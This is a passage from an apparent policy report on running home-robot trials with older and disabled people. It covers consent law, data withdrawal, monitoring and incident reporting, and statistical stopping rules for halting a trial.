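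If the woman had consented in March and lost capacity in July, her consent would lapse in England. The team would have to withdraw her, or get approval under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* and consult her son. The EU's Article 64 covers people who neither gave nor refused consent before losing capacity, so her earlier consent seems to stand there, although national law could add conditions. In Australia, the team should follow her earlier wishes unless circumstances have changed and following them would be against her best interests.

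The rules also differ on dissent. If a participant pushed the robot away but couldn't explain why, English law would protect her, because it covers any sign of resistance. The EU rule might not. The Australian approach allows that something else may have upset her, but it also gives a team more room to keep trying. English law seems the best model for home robots, since pausing one usually does little harm. But the law has an exception for treatment that researchers can't stop without a significant risk to the participant's health, and a team might be tempted to describe its robot as treatment.

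### Consent and withdrawal under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, companies must obtain informed consent before a real-world test. They must tell people the test's aims and length, their right to leave, and how to have the system's decisions reversed. The article does not require an interview, a check of understanding or time to think. It mentions only "possible inconvenience", whereas the device rules mention risks. A company should still explain that its robot could knock someone over, because the Act's definition of consent, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, requires information on everything relevant to the decision.

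Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires consent from the participants themselves, and mentions a representative only as someone who may receive a copy of the consent form. Under Article 60(5), a participant "or their legally designated representative" may withdraw. But neither article explains how to enrol someone who cannot consent, and the Act doesn't clearly allow a representative to consent for them.

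It seems more likely that people who can't consent can't take part, though one could argue that national guardianship law lets a guardian consent for them. The Act defines consent as the participant's own expression of willingness. The EU's regulation on medicine trials, available from EUR-Lex, has a very similar definition but adds a clause for people who lack capacity, so legislators had a model and didn't use it. Article 60(5) does mention representatives, but they could be there to act for participants who lose capacity during a test.

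In a medical robot trial, the device rules could therefore let a representative enrol a person whom the AI Act might exclude. A company that wants to include such people should get the authority's view in writing rather than treat 30 days without a reply as approval.

Article 60(5) lets participants leave at any time without giving a reason or facing a penalty, and request immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Under the device rules, however, researchers may keep using data they collected with consent before the person withdrew. Consent to the test is separate from consent to data processing, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* explains, so one signature may not cover both.

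If a company has trained a model on recordings of participants' voices, deleting the recordings doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Withdrawing consent also doesn't affect "activities already carried out", and the company could argue that these include training. Before participants consent, the company should tell them whether, if they withdraw, it would retrain the model without their data or only delete the recordings.

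### Consent to software that will change

Researchers can't describe everything a learning system will do, because its behaviour in the fifth month may depend on events in the first four and on software nobody has written yet. They can still explain what the system will not be allowed to do and how people will hear about changes.

The simplest approach is to ask once for consent to a range of changes. A participant might agree that the robot may change the timing and wording of its reminders, but may not enter the bathroom, move faster than a slow walk or send video to anyone new. This suits a robot that adapts gradually, because there is no single moment at which to ask again. The participant has little to do, but the developer has to write limits that the developer can enforce. The limits also have to be specific, because a participant asked to consent to "improvements to the service" would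 learn almost nothing about what might change.

Seeking fresh consent for every change gives people more information but takes much more time. A developer that updates its robot every two weeks will release 13 updates in six months. Explaining each one for half an hour in ten homes would take 65 hours, and people who hear 13 explanations will probably stop listening. It makes more sense to ask only about material changes, such as a new task, a new sensor, less supervision or the possibility of a more serious injury. The team has to ask before it installs the change, because the NHMRC statement treats retrospective consent to research as unethical.

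Participants could also be allowed to refuse any update. This would help someone with dementia who is used to the robot's voice and routine and would find a change upsetting. But the developer would then have to support old versions, and a trial with ten homes split across three versions would provide little evidence about any one version. Participants also can't refuse an update when an outside supplier replaces the model on its own servers. And if the old version has a dangerous fault, the only safe choices are to update or to stop using the robot.

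A trial can combine these approaches by getting consent to written limits, asking again before going beyond them, and letting participants refuse anything except urgent safety fixes. If a participant couldn't follow the explanation, a representative or consultee would need the same information.

Some people also want a say over individual movements. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026), four older adults watched videos of motorised drawers and a robotic cart. They often wanted the system to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, but they were happy for the cart to come unasked when their hands were full. Four people's reactions to videos are weak evidence about daily life. Still, asking before a movement gives people some protection against a change that nobody explained, unless the questions are so frequent that people say yes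 automatically.

### Spouses, carers, visitors and remote operators

A robot in a living room can record anyone who comes in. One Co-STAR participant had professional carers visiting three times a day, and another invited two friends with dementia to watch a session. Akinrintoyo and Salomons chose not to collect video, which avoids much of the problem, but a microphone can still pick up a guest's voice.

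Research rules cover only some of these people. Under the US Common Rule, a user's wife may become a research participant if researchers collect identifiable private information about her. The Australian definition includes people whom researchers observe, even those who don't know they are being observed. A visitor might not count under either definition if the robot could trip them but records nothing about them.

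A participant's wife may live with a robot for months, including while she is asleep, and a researcher can ask for her consent. Driverless car companies, by contrast, cannot ask every pedestrian in a city, so public authorities decide on pedestrians' behalf when they issue test permits. Pedestrians also already face danger from human drivers, and each one is usually near a test vehicle for only a few seconds.

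Every adult who lives in the home should therefore agree before the robot arrives, with the same safeguards for anyone who lacks capacity. But a controlling husband could then veto a robot that would let his wife eat without his help. Before giving up, the team could look for a compromise, such as keeping the robot in her room.

Paid carers are less free to refuse, because the home is their workplace and their employer may have agreed to the trial. They may also worry that a manager will use the recordings to judge their work. The team should get a written promise that this won't happen and let carers park the robot while they are there. Occasional visitors can't realistically study a consent form on the doorstep. A notice at the door helps, but it is safer to keep the robot at its charger with the camera off until they leave.

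Some technical choices reduce the data collection that participants must consent to. In the ETH Zurich home study, the voice software saved a sentence only when it detected the robot's name, Donkey, and did not keep the raw audio. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend blurring images when detail is unnecessary, and showing people what the system is sensing and who can see the data. They also note that clinicians may want detailed records while residents want strict limits, so a team can't assume everyone will choose the same settings.

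Teleoperation effectively lets another person into the home. The household should know who employs the operators, which country they work in, when they can connect and whether they can record. A light and a sound should signal each connection, and a resident should have to accept it except in kinds of emergency agreed beforehand. This matters even if the robot usually works by itself, because after a few weeks without a connection people may forget that an operator can connect.

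### Whether trials should include people who cannot consent

Many teams avoid these problems by recruiting only people who can consent, and they have good reasons. Someone who doesn't understand a trial may not recognise its dangers or be able to report harm afterwards. A relative who decides for them may be exhausted and want the robot for their own relief. English law and the EU device rules therefore allow trials to include people who lack capacity only if a study of people with capacity could not provide equally good evidence.

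But excluding people who lack capacity can postpone the risk to them and make it harder to control. Suppose a company tests its robot on 100 people with capacity and then sells 10,000, of which 1,000 go to homes where someone has moderate dementia. Those 1,000 homes would be the first real test with such users, without stages, monitoring or a consultee. Someone who forgets what the robot is might hit it, run from it or follow a mistaken instruction. People with capacity would rarely do these things, so a trial that included only them would not provide comparable evidence. The legal condition for including people who lack capacity may therefore be easier to meet than researchers assume.

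The NHMRC statement calls including people with ill-health or disability an ethical imperative and warns against excluding them because of labels. According to the NHMRC, the 2025 revision reflects strong trends towards including people at increased risk of harm. Victoria Shepherd, who studies research involving adults who lack capacity, argues that people with dementia should have an equal opportunity to take part at any stage of the disease.

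As with frail participants, it seems better to admit people who lack capacity, under tight limits, once a team has tested its robot's basic safety than to wait until the robot is on sale. The robot's first tasks should be ones that might help them.

Disabled people have long objected to overprotection. In 1972, the American advocate Robert Perske wrote of the "dignity of risk", arguing that people with intellectual disabilities need the ordinary risks that other people live with and learn from. Other adults can climb ladders and ride motorcycles without a committee's approval. A man who can't use his hands may reasonably accept some bruises for the chance to eat without a carer, and an ethics board that forbids it may be substituting its priorities for his.

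On the advice of ETH Zurich's ethics commission, Scheidemann and colleagues framed their home study as a contract of collaboration with their participant, Samuel Kunz, because he had helped develop the system and was its expert operator. The commission still reviewed the proposal, and the researchers confirmed his consent again before publishing video of him and his home. This arrangement seems right for someone with his experience. But a contract can oblige a person to finish the work, so any contract of this kind should preserve a research participant's right to leave at any time.

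The right to take risks is strongest when a person understands the risks and has a decent alternative. With a new robot that learns, even the engineers may not know all the risks, and a person who would otherwise have to move into a nursing home may accept almost any risk.

The argument is harder to apply to people who cannot decide. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities forbids scientific experiments on anyone without their free consent. In 2014, the committee that monitors it called on countries to replace decisions by guardians with support for people's own decisions. Applied strictly, these positions could exclude a woman with advanced dementia from research altogether, because no amount of support would enable her to consent. A quick screening test may overstate how many people are in her position. Some people whom trials now turn away could probably consent if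 they were given a shorter explanation and a demonstration at the time of day when they think most clearly.

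## What is monitored during a trial, and by whom

After the researchers leave, they learn about a trial mostly from the robot's sensors and from people who are busy with other things. A small incident can go unreported to those who decide whether the trial is safe.

### From a nudge to a report

Suppose a robot carrying a drink turns in a narrow hallway and nudges the walking frame of an 84-year-old woman. She stumbles, grabs the door frame and stays on her feet. This is a near miss if she is unhurt and an adverse event if she bruises her wrist. Somebody has to detect the nudge, classify it, judge its cause, report it and respond.

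If a robot nudges a woman's walking frame while her daughter is in the hallway, the contact is easy to detect. If the woman lives alone, the robot has to register the contact itself, and the frame may be light enough to slide away without triggering a bumper. Otherwise the team will hear of the nudge only if she tells someone. In Mahmood and Huang's month-long study, participants often texted the researchers about problems without being prompted, which works well for people who can text and who remember. But in a 1988 study by Steven Cummings and colleagues, 13% to 32% of older people with confirmed falls did not recall falling, depending on the period they were asked about. If the woman has dementia, the first sign of the nudge may be a bruise that a nurse notices four days later.

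Classification works best when it leaves little to judgement. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, defines a crash broadly in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice about its crash-reporting order. An automated car can count as involved even if it only contributed to another vehicle's collision. A home trial could likewise log any contact with a participant or anything she is holding, and any stumble within a metre of the robot. Even simple categories can be misapplied. NHTSA says on its crash data page that companies have reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, and vice versa. When a participant lives alone, nobody can see whether she is hurt, so the team should probably treat every contact as an adverse event until someone has checked.

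To judge the cause, the team needs to know whether the event would have happened anyway. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, notes that a single case can sometimes be enough to link a rare reaction to a treatment. But older people have heart attacks with or without treatment, so investigators have to compare the rates in treated and untreated groups. If the robot's camera shows it pushing the frame, one case is enough. If the woman falls an hour later and can't say whether she felt dizzy or was stepping around the robot, that fall alone is almost no evidence about the robot's safety.

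An incident can be reported late or not at all if the first person to learn of it is a home-care worker who doesn't know that the trial has reporting deadlines. A phone number on the robot would help. The team also needs someone who can visit the same day, because an engineer can stop the robot remotely but can't examine an injured user.

The team should also save the evidence after a serious incident. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a company must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A robot that learns continuously may alter itself overnight, so engineers should copy its software and settings before it resumes work.

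### What to measure

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose measures for aged-care robots that go well beyond accuracy. The table draws mainly on their list.

| Measure | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries and near misses | Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt | Both look rare if participants forget or cannot describe them |
| False alarms per resident per day | Too many teach people to ignore alerts | An average can hide one home with ten a day |
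| Time to recover from a fault | The participant may have no help until the system recovers | The clock may start when someone notices the fault, hours after it began |
| Remote interventions | They show how much the system depends on people | The count falls if operators become slower to respond |
| Pause and mute actions | They may show that the system is annoying or intrusive | Zero may mean that the participant cannot find the button |
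| Carer workload | The robot may move work to the carer instead of saving it | Carers may not count the time they spend restarting it |

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also recommend tracking repair times and weekly support requests, and note that domestic trials have no standard way of reporting maintenance. Few datasets record when settings, staff or consent changed, which makes other measurements hard to interpret. For example, if a participant mutes the robot twice as often in week six, the team needs to know whether the robot's software was updated in week five.

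Sensors are poor at detecting harms that build up slowly, such as lost skills. If a robot brings a man tea every afternoon, the team could ask him to make it himself before the trial and every two months after it starts. The team could also count visits and phone calls in an ordinary week before the trial, then repeat the count later. A trial should record both the afternoon out that Brenda Marquis gains when she goes to her mahjong game and the company her husband loses while she is away.

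Distress is harder to measure in someone who can't describe it. One option is the Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia, which clinicians complete after speaking to both the carer and the patient. Carers can also note when the person paces, refuses food or avoids a room. But dementia can cause all of these by itself, so here too the team needs a comparison group.

### Why most fall alarms are false

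Suppose a man falls once a year and has a detector that catches 95% of falls. It also raises one false alarm every two days, perhaps because he drops heavily into his armchair. In a year, that makes 0.95 real alerts on average and 182.5 false ones:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 182.5) ≈ 1 ÷ 193

About 1 alert in 190 is for a real fall. A detector that caught every fall would raise this only to about 1 in 184, but cutting false alarms to one a month would raise it to about 1 in 14. The proportion also depends on how often the person falls. With the original detector, it would be about 1 in 49 for someone who falls four times a year.

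If each false alarm takes a carer five minutes, she will spend about 15 hours a year on them. If she lives 20 minutes away and drives over every time, she will spend more than 120 hours. She may reasonably start finishing the washing-up before she responds, or silencing her phone at night.

In a laboratory experiment published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. A daughter who thinks her father may be on the floor will surely respond more often than that. But if she responds to only half the alerts, she and the detector together will catch fewer than half of his falls, because the detector also misses some.

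The robot could ask "Are you all right?" before alerting her. Suppose this cancels 90% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the real ones because some people say they are fine while lying on the floor. About 1 alert in 22 would then be real, but the system would catch only 85.5% of falls. It would catch even fewer for a man who answers yes to most questions.

Paid staff could take the alerts instead. For 100 such homes, a monitoring centre would receive 50 false alarms a day and a real alert about every four days. The detector would also miss about five falls a year across those homes. The alarm log doesn't record missed falls, so the team needs another way to find them, such as monthly calls or hospital records.

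### What each watcher can see

The participant is the only person who is always there when the system is in use, but may be asleep, may forget, or may hide a fall for fear of having to move to a care home. A carer can notice changes in mood and routine that no sensor records, but only when she is there, and she may want the trial to continue because it gives her time off. A remote operator can respond within seconds but sees only what the cameras show.

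The developer has logs from every home and can find patterns that no family could. It also has a financial reason to interpret the logs favourably. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and in 2024 the company admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

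A data monitoring committee has no product to sell and can compare the groups in a trial, but it meets only occasionally and depends on the data it receives. Regulators can compare companies and order changes, but they usually learn of an event days or weeks later. Both can therefore help decide whether a trial should continue, but neither can respond in time to help a user who has fallen.

### When the safeguard is a person

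Many trials rely on someone to take over when the system fails. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator at the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked back at the road about one second before impact.

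The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing its operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. Its engineers, worried about false alarms, had made the software wait one second before emergency braking. The car didn't warn the operator until that second was nearly over, about 0.2 seconds before impact.

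People tend to pay less attention to a machine that nearly always works, which safety researchers call automation complacency. A carer is in a worse position than Uber's operator, because she usually has no training or fixed shifts and has other things to do. If a plan names her as the safety observer, it should say what she has to notice and when she may stop watching. If she agrees, the team could also send her one test alert a month and time her response. These tests matter more as the robot improves, because she will have fewer real faults to keep her alert.

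Remote operators can make similar mistakes, often with a delayed picture and little idea of what happened before they connected. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had submitted four more crash reports to NHTSA, including one classed as a remote operator collision. That label links the crash to remote control but doesn't show whether the operator, the connection or the handover was at fault.

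NHTSA's order covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time within 30 seconds before the crash, partly because of confusion during handovers. A home trial should also keep data from before an operator takes over. Without it, investigators might blame the operator for a situation that the software created.

An operator may also have too many machines to watch. In 2023, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. If one operator watched 20 robots that each needed help 3% of the time, at random times, two or more would need help at once about 12% of the time. A bad software update could make all 20 need help together.

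### Who sits on a data monitoring committee

A data monitoring committee is generally the only oversight group that sees results by treatment group while a trial is running. The ethics board usually sees only combined results. FDA recommends that the committee include clinicians from the relevant specialties, people with trial experience, and a biostatistician. The sponsor should also consider adding a technology expert and, for unusually risky trials, an ethicist. The committee for a home robot trial might include a geriatrician, a statistician, a robotics engineer, and someone who has a disability or cares for a person who does.

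Committee members should have no other role in the trial and, apart from their committee fee, no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the product are usually unsuitable too. The sponsor normally helps to choose the members, so their independence depends partly on how well the sponsor follows these rules. A charter, ideally written before anyone enrols, should set out what data the committee will see, when it will meet and what it may recommend.

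FDA rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials that do not get consent from every participant. The agency strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness, and considers the inclusion of vulnerable people another reason to have one. But it recognises that a short trial may end before a committee can help. For a one-week trial like Co-STAR, an independent doctor who can review each event within a day would probably be better.

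FDA also advises against letting the committee decide whether an event meets the trial's definitions, because its members may know which treatment the person received. A separate panel that doesn't know the treatment should decide. In a robot trial, someone could remove references to the robot from each fall report before the panel reads it, although this would be hard to do when the person tripped over the robot.

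The 2024 draft guidance would replace a version from 2006, but Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* describes it as neither final nor in effect. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the device industry group AdvaMed criticized the draft for focusing too much on drugs and seeming to overlook trials without control groups. The draft says that a committee can be useful in such a trial, but it offers little help with judging falls without a comparison group.

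### How quickly someone has to report harm

| | US device trials | Article 73 of the EU AI Act | US crash-reporting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must report | Unanticipated serious harm or problems associated with the device | Serious incidents, including death and serious harm to health | Specified crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance |
| Deadline | 10 working days after the sponsor learns of it | 15 days after the company learns of it, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 calendar days for the most serious crashes, or the 15th of the next month for less serious automated-driving crashes |
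| Evidence of cause | The sponsor evaluates the event and reports the result | A reasonably likely link is enough | An unverified allegation of a crash is enough |
| Near misses | Only if they count as serious unanticipated problems | Not covered | Not covered |

If a participant breaks her hip, the deadline for reporting it under the device rule or Article 73 is about two weeks. The deadline is five days if an automated car crashes on a public road and someone is taken to hospital. An American device sponsor may not have to send an urgent report if its plan already lists hip fractures of similar severity and frequency as a risk.

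If she only bruises her wrist, neither the device rule nor Article 73 would normally require an urgent report. The car order requires a report within five days if an automated car hits a pedestrian or someone in a wheelchair and causes even a bruise.

The reporting duties in Article 73 mainly concern products on the market, but Article 60 applies them to real-world tests. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendment does not appear to have postponed it, although here too it is unclear which products count as high-risk before 2028. For robots that count as machinery, equivalent duties have to come through machinery law. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a template for Article 73 reports.

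For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's device rules cover injuries in a trial. Those rules come closest to covering near misses, because they require sponsors to report device faults that might have caused serious harm in less fortunate circumstances. EU guidance gives sponsors two days to report an event that shows an imminent risk of death or serious injury and needs prompt action, and seven days for other reportable events.

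NHTSA amended its order in April 2025, removing a one-day deadline for reporting some crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car and caused no more than $1,000 of damage. In May 2026, it decided to keep the amended order while it works on a permanent regulation. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from 110 companies.

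Some commenters wanted the order to cover near misses and total mileage, but NHTSA refused because of the extra work for companies. That is understandable for a system meant to give early warning of defects across thousands of cars, but without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A ten-home trial should collect near misses and exposure, which the robot can easily record as hours worked.

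### What close monitoring costs in privacy

If a participant falls once a year, a camera that runs continuously would record about 8,760 hours of home life for each fall. Mahmood and Huang's voice assistant logs included insults and declarations of love. These remarks were useful to researchers because they were unguarded, but for the same reason, people may not want anyone to keep them.

According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, some older people feel safer with monitoring, while others reject it even when it could help. Families sometimes want more monitoring than the resident does. Each of the main ways to protect privacy removes information an investigator might need.

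| Protection | What it can hide from investigators |
|---|---|
| Process data on the robot and save only summaries | Any event that the software failed to recognise, such as a light contact with a walking frame |
| Blur images or voices | A grimace, slurred speech or an unsuitable pair of shoes |
| Delete recordings after a few days | The cause of an injury that someone discovers two weeks later |
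| Keep cameras out of bathrooms and bedrooms | Falls in the bath or while getting out of bed |
| Let people pause the sensors | Everything during the pause, including an argument or rough handling by a carer |
| Restrict each person's access to the data | A pattern that becomes obvious only when someone compares several homes |
| Train models without collecting raw data centrally | Which household's data led to a harmful change |

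Other sensors can fill some of these gaps. Without filming him, a pressure mat beside the bed can show that a man got up at 3 a.m. and didn't return, but not whether he tripped over the robot.

The team could also have the robot overwrite its recordings every ten minutes unless it detects a contact or someone presses a button to keep them. Investigators would then see little beyond the minutes around an incident. They would still lose the recording of the hallway nudge if the bumper didn't register it and the woman didn't press the button. With the participant's agreement, the team could keep longer recordings for the first two weeks of each stage, when unfamiliar faults are most likely, and then return to ten minutes.

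## When a trial must stop

When a team learns that its robot has hurt or nearly hurt someone, it has to decide what to stop. The 84-year-old woman whose walking frame the robot nudged in her hallway can tell it to stop moving. The study doctor can decide that she is too unsteady to live with the robot and withdraw her from the trial. If robots have been nudging frames in other homes too, the team may have to halt the trial everywhere.

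### Who may stop what

Halting a trial requires more evidence than stopping a robot's arm, because an unnecessary halt can leave 20 people without help they have come to rely on, while an unnecessary arm stop wastes a few seconds.

| Decision | Who should be able to take it | What should restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an action | Anyone in the home, a remote operator, or the robot's own software | A person who has checked that nobody is hurt and the way is clear |
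| Withdraw one participant | The participant, at any time and without a reason; a representative; the study doctor on safety grounds | Fresh consent, after the team has dealt with the cause |
| Halt the whole trial | The company or university running it, the ethics board or the regulator, often on a data monitoring committee's advice | A known cause, a tested fix, and agreement from someone outside the developer |

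A visitor who has never seen the robot should be able to stop it. What the robot does after it is stopped needs as much thought as the stop button. Standing still is usually safe, but not if the robot is holding a man halfway out of his chair. A robot that has touched someone shouldn't restart on a timer, because a person who has hit her head may be lying there silently.

Withdrawals can distort the safety record. Suppose 20 homes have had six near misses, and the three homes that had five of them drop out. The remaining 17 homes have had only one, so the robot looks much safer than it is. The team has to keep the events from those three homes in its count, and should ask everyone who leaves whether safety was the reason.

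Under American device rules, a sponsor that decides an unexpected harmful effect poses an unreasonable risk must end the affected parts of the study within five working days of that decision, and no later than 15 working days after it first heard of the effect. If the device poses a significant risk, the sponsor can't resume without approval from the FDA and the ethics board. The board can also suspend its approval of a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

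These rules don't specify how many bruises or near misses amount to an unreasonable risk. A team can settle that before the trial by setting a stopping boundary, the number of harms at which the trial pauses or ends. Some events don't need a boundary. For example, if a robot clearly causes a death, the trial should pause that day. Boundaries are for events that could be bad luck, such as three stumbles in a month, because people who have spent two years building the robot will be tempted to blame bad luck every time.

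### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a trial ends without a single injury. The true injury rate could still be above zero, and it is possible to calculate how far above. If injuries happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

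At any higher rate, the trial would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one injury. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 20 homes each use a robot for four hours a day for 90 days, the trial covers 7,200 robot-hours. If nobody is injured, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is 3 in 7,200, or one injury per 2,400 hours. Each home would take 600 days to reach 2,400 hours, so a trial with no injuries can't rule out a robot that injures someone in each home every 600 days on average. At that rate, 10,000 robots would injure about 17 people a day.

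An update weakens the evidence further. If the developer changes the software on day 45 and the count restarts, the final version has only 3,600 hours of use, and the limit becomes one injury per home every 300 days. With an update every fortnight and a restart each time, the limit could never be better than one every 93 days. Restarting the whole count is too harsh when an update changes only the wording of a reminder, but a team that wants to keep the old hours should have to explain why the change couldn't affect injuries.

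The collision rate must also be calculated from the hours the robots spend moving. If the robots in this example moved only 2% of the time, as MoveCare's did, the trial would include 144 hours of movement. Having no collisions in that time would rule out only a rate above one per 48 hours of movement.

To rule out a rate of one injury per home every ten years, the same 20 homes would need about 18 months without an injury or a relevant update. If one injury occurred in the 7,200 hours, the upper limit on the injury rate would rise from 3 ÷ T to about 4.7 ÷ T, or one per home every 380 days.

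### Why checking often raises false alarms

A larger trial might compare falls in homes with a robot and homes without one. If the robot makes no difference to falls, a single statistical test at the 5% level will still show a difference 5% of the time. If the committee runs the test at five evenly spaced points during the trial and would act on any significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

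Repeated looks raise the chance of a false alarm because luck varies during a trial. A cluster of falls in March might have balanced out by June, but a committee that looks in March sees only the cluster. The total chance is less than 25% because each look includes all the data from earlier looks. In about half of these false alarms, the robot would wrongly appear to prevent falls, and in the other half, to cause them.

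The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is extremely strict at first and relaxes towards the end. The table gives both sets of thresholds for five looks, and the number of falls that would cross each one if all of them happened in homes with a robot and the two groups were the same size.

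| Look | Pocock level | Falls needed | O'Brien-Fleming level | Falls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 7 | 0.0005% | 19 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 7 | 0.13% | 11 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 7 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 7 | 2.3% | 7 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 7 | 4.1% | 6 |

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary works well for tests of benefit. It prevents a company from declaring success early after a lucky first month, and it reduces the trial's power at the final look very little. It seems a bad choice for tests of harm. At the first look, a committee that followed it strictly would continue the trial after 18 falls in the robot homes and none in the others, when any sensible committee would stop. Pocock's boundary allows a trial to stop much sooner, but makes it harder to detect a moderate difference at the final look. A trial can use one boundary for benefit and another for harm, and a trial of a home robot probably should.

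### A rule for near misses

The early stages of a home trial often have no comparison group, and a team with 20 robots in people's homes will want to look at the record every day. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed during the Second World War to check batches of military supplies, allows this.

The team first chooses an acceptable rate of near misses and an unacceptable one, say one and three per 1,000 robot-hours. It also chooses what risk of error to accept, such as a 5% chance of stopping a robot with the acceptable rate and a 10% chance of passing one with the unacceptable rate.

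The test keeps a score of how much better the unacceptable rate explains the record than the acceptable rate does. A near miss is three times as likely at the unacceptable rate, so each one adds ln(3), or 1.099. Every hour makes the unacceptable rate slightly less plausible, so each one subtracts 0.002, the difference between the two rates. After k near misses in T hours, the score is:

1.099k − 0.002T

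The trial stops if the score rises to ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05), which is 2.89, and the robot passes if the score falls to ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95), which is −2.25. The trial continues while the score is between these limits. At 1,000 hours, four near misses give a score of 2.39 and five give 3.49, so the fifth stops the trial. With no near misses, the score reaches −2.25 after about 1,126 hours, or about two weeks if 20 homes each use the robot for four hours a day.

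The same arithmetic gives a table that a nurse could use without a calculator.

| Near misses so far | Stop if the latest came within | Pass once the trial reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,126 hours |
| 1 | – | 1,675 hours |
| 2 | – | 2,224 hours |
| 3 | 203 hours | 2,774 hours |
| 4 | 752 hours | 3,323 hours |
| 5 | 1,301 hours | 3,872 hours |

The trial stops if three near misses occur in the first two and a half days, but two never stop it, however close together they are. A robot with the unacceptable rate would run for roughly 2,000 hours on average, and have about six near misses, before the test reached a decision. With the same error rates, the test would need about 4,000 hours if the data were analysed only once, at the end.

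The choice of rates matters more than the formula. If the team had called two near misses per 1,000 hours unacceptable instead of three, a robot with no near misses would have needed 2,251 hours to pass. There is no statistical reason to prefer either rate. The choice depends on how much harm a near miss could have caused, and participants and carers should help make it because they are the ones who could be hurt.

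Passing is evidence that the rate of near misses is below three per 1,000 hours, but not that it is as low as one. It also shows little about injuries because 1,126 hours is too short to assess them.

A team should also restart the score at each update or new stage. Suppose a robot runs for 3,000 hours without a near miss, and then an update makes it clumsy. If the old hours still counted, the trial would continue until at least the ninth near miss. With a restarted score, three near misses in quick succession would be enough to stop it.

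### When events come from the same home

These calculations assume that every robot-hour carries the same risk, whichever home it comes from. But homes differ, so 360 hours in one flat are less informative than 36 hours in each of ten flats.

If a robot is dangerous only in homes with a loose rug across a doorway, and one home in ten has such a rug, the chance that none of the 20 trial homes has one is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Running the trial longer in the same homes would not reveal this kind of hazard, but adding homes could. It would take 29 homes to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. At that same 5% threshold, a trial that finds no danger in 20 homes still can't rule out that the robot is dangerous in about 14% of all homes.

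Clustering can also make a robot look worse than it is. Suppose all five near misses in the first 1,000 hours come from one flat, where the robot clips the same man's walking stick every afternoon because he leans it against the charger. The score crosses the boundary, but halting the other 19 robots might achieve little. The sensible response is probably to stop that robot, find the cause, and check whether anyone else keeps a stick near the charger.

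A team can explain away almost any failure by pointing to something unusual about the home where it happened, so it should write its counting rule before the trial. The team might count near misses with the same cause, in the same home and on the same day, as one event, and pause the trial in any home after three events, whatever the total across all homes. In larger trials, statisticians can estimate how much homes differ and widen the limits to match. Twenty homes and five events provide too little data for that, so it is better to publish the count for each home so that readers can see the pattern.

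A shared cause can also link homes that have nothing else in common. If every robot receives an update on Monday night and seven homes have a near miss on Tuesday, the near misses clearly should not be treated as independent, and nobody should wait for them to cross a stopping boundary before halting the trial.

### How many false alarms a safety rule should allow

The convention of a 5% false alarm rate comes from tests of benefit. If a trial wrongly concludes that a robot prevents falls, thousands of people may buy one, and some may give up an alarm pendant or a visiting carer. Wrongly pausing a trial for safety is usually much less serious, because engineers lose only a week or two looking for a fault that isn't there. It therefore makes sense for safety checks to allow more false alarms in return for catching real problems sooner.

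If the team in the near-miss example accepts a 20% chance of stopping a robot with the acceptable rate, the upper threshold falls from 2.89 to ln(0.90 ÷ 0.20), or 1.50. The trial then stops after two near misses within 346 hours, three within 895, or four within 1,445. At 1,000 hours, four near misses stop the trial instead of five. That difference matters when frail people are alone with the robot, because the event avoided could break someone's hip.

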